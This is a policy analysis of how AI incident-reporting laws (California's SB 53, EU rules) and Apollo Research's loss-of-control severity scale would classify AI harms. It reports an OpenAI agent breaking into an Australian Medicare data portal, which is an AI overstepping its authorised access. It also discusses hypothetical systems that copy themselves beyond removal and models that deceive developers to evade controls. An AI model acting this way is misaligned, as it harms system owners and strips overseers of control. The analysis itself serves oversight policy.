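Suppose someone uses a model's expert help to make a nerve agent and kills 30 people, and a month later a different person does the same in another city. Together the attacks kill 60 people, but neither exceeds the threshold of 50 deaths. The developer should have considered this danger beforehand, since a single attack of this kind could foreseeably have killed more than 50 people. But on the most natural reading of SB 53, the developer wouldn't have to report either attack to officials afterwards, because nobody stole the model and it stayed under its users' control.

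None of the three laws defines what counts as a single incident. If one AI system disables 20 hospitals in a week and three patients die in each, a prosecutor would count one attack with 60 deaths, while the company's lawyers might count 20 attacks with three deaths each. The definition also treats deaths and damage separately, so an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither threshold, although it reaches 80% of the one for deaths and 90% of the one for damage.

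Gradual harms may never produce an incident. If people slowly lose influence over companies and governments, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, no single event would kill more than 50 people. The loss wouldn't be property damage, and much of it would come from AI systems doing what their users asked, which is not on the list of dangerous conduct. The European definition could cover this loss because it refers to society as a whole, but a regulator would struggle to show when the effect became significant.

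Lowering the threshold to one death would cover the nerve-agent attacks but not gradual harms. It would also cover events that hardly anyone would call catastrophic. A better solution is to use different thresholds for different duties, as the laws already do to some extent. A company can reasonably report a single injury when it loses control of a model, but it needn't prepare for every possible injury as thoroughly as for an epidemic.

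### A logarithmic scale for loss of control

Stix and colleagues, who work at the research organisation Apollo Research, tried to give policymakers a finer scale. In their *Loss of Control Playbook*, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Twelve were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They then gave each a score for severity:

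score = 100 × log10(cost in dollars) / log10(550 trillion).

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion, the value used for human extinction, scores 100. Each tenfold increase adds 6.8 points.

| Cost | Score |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 41 |
| $1 billion, the damage threshold in SB 53 | 61 |
| $1.4 billion | 62 |
| $200 billion, the lowest reading of OpenAI's threshold | 77 |
| $275 trillion | 98 |
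| $550 trillion | 100 |

Stix and colleagues divide the scale into three degrees. An event below $1.4 billion is a "deviation". They set this boundary by adjusting for inflation the $1 billion minimum cost at which a 2011 US government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. An event above the boundary is "bounded loss of control" if people can contain it, perhaps at great expense. "Strict loss of control" is extinction or something equally severe and permanent. The middle category covers 5.6 orders of magnitude, so it can include both a large theft and a world war.

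The $550 trillion value for extinction is low, at about $69,000 for each of 8 billion people. At $7 million per life, the lower value in Shulman and Thornley's calculations, the total would be $56 quadrillion, roughly a hundred times as much, even without counting future generations. Using that total would raise the score on this scale only from 100 to 114.

The playbook's graph has a second axis for persistence, meaning how difficult it is to stop the AI system and the harmful process it has started. Few of the scenarios had enough detail to estimate this separately, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both axes. They argue that harms that last longer usually cost more, and cite evidence from blackouts, heatwaves and recessions. Using one figure for both axes would put any set of scenarios on a diagonal line, so the graph is not evidence that severe events are also persistent.

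Using one figure for both damage and persistence hides cases in which a system does less damage but is harder to stop. Suppose an AI system steals $2 billion in an afternoon, and engineers then shut it down. A second system copies itself onto thousands of computers and nobody can remove it, but it does only $1 million of damage a year for ten years. The first scores 63 for persistence and the second 47, although the second is harder to stop. A policymaker who relied on these scores would put too little effort into finding ways to shut down systems that spread.

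Stix and colleagues also exclude gradual disempowerment because its nature is uncertain. Even if they included it, it might cause no economic loss to enter into the formula. They acknowledge these limits and suggest that later studies could measure effects on health or wellbeing instead.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

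SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time. If the agent acted without meaningful human oversight, its cyberattack was a kind of conduct that the law lists. But the effects were minor, far below the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so no catastrophic risk had materialised. The breach would not count as a loss of control unless it injured someone. OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if the agent had also deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

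The breach also falls well short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and it would be a "deviation" on Apollo Research's scale. But if an agent broke into a health insurer's portal in France and exposed patients' records, the breach could meet the European definition of a serious incident without any injury or large cost, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right.

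The Medicare breach probably belongs near the bottom of any scale of direct harm. It matters more for what it revealed about how agents behave and how slowly the news reached the people responsible for the portal. Like the accident at Three Mile Island, it was a signal of possible future trouble. A law meant to give early warning should therefore require reports of some events because of what the AI system did, regardless of the damage. The California Legislature did this for models that deceive their developers, and could extend the requirement to agents that break into other people's systems.

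Even that might not have helped Australia. Companies send their reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them out of the public record. State officials may pass them on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments.
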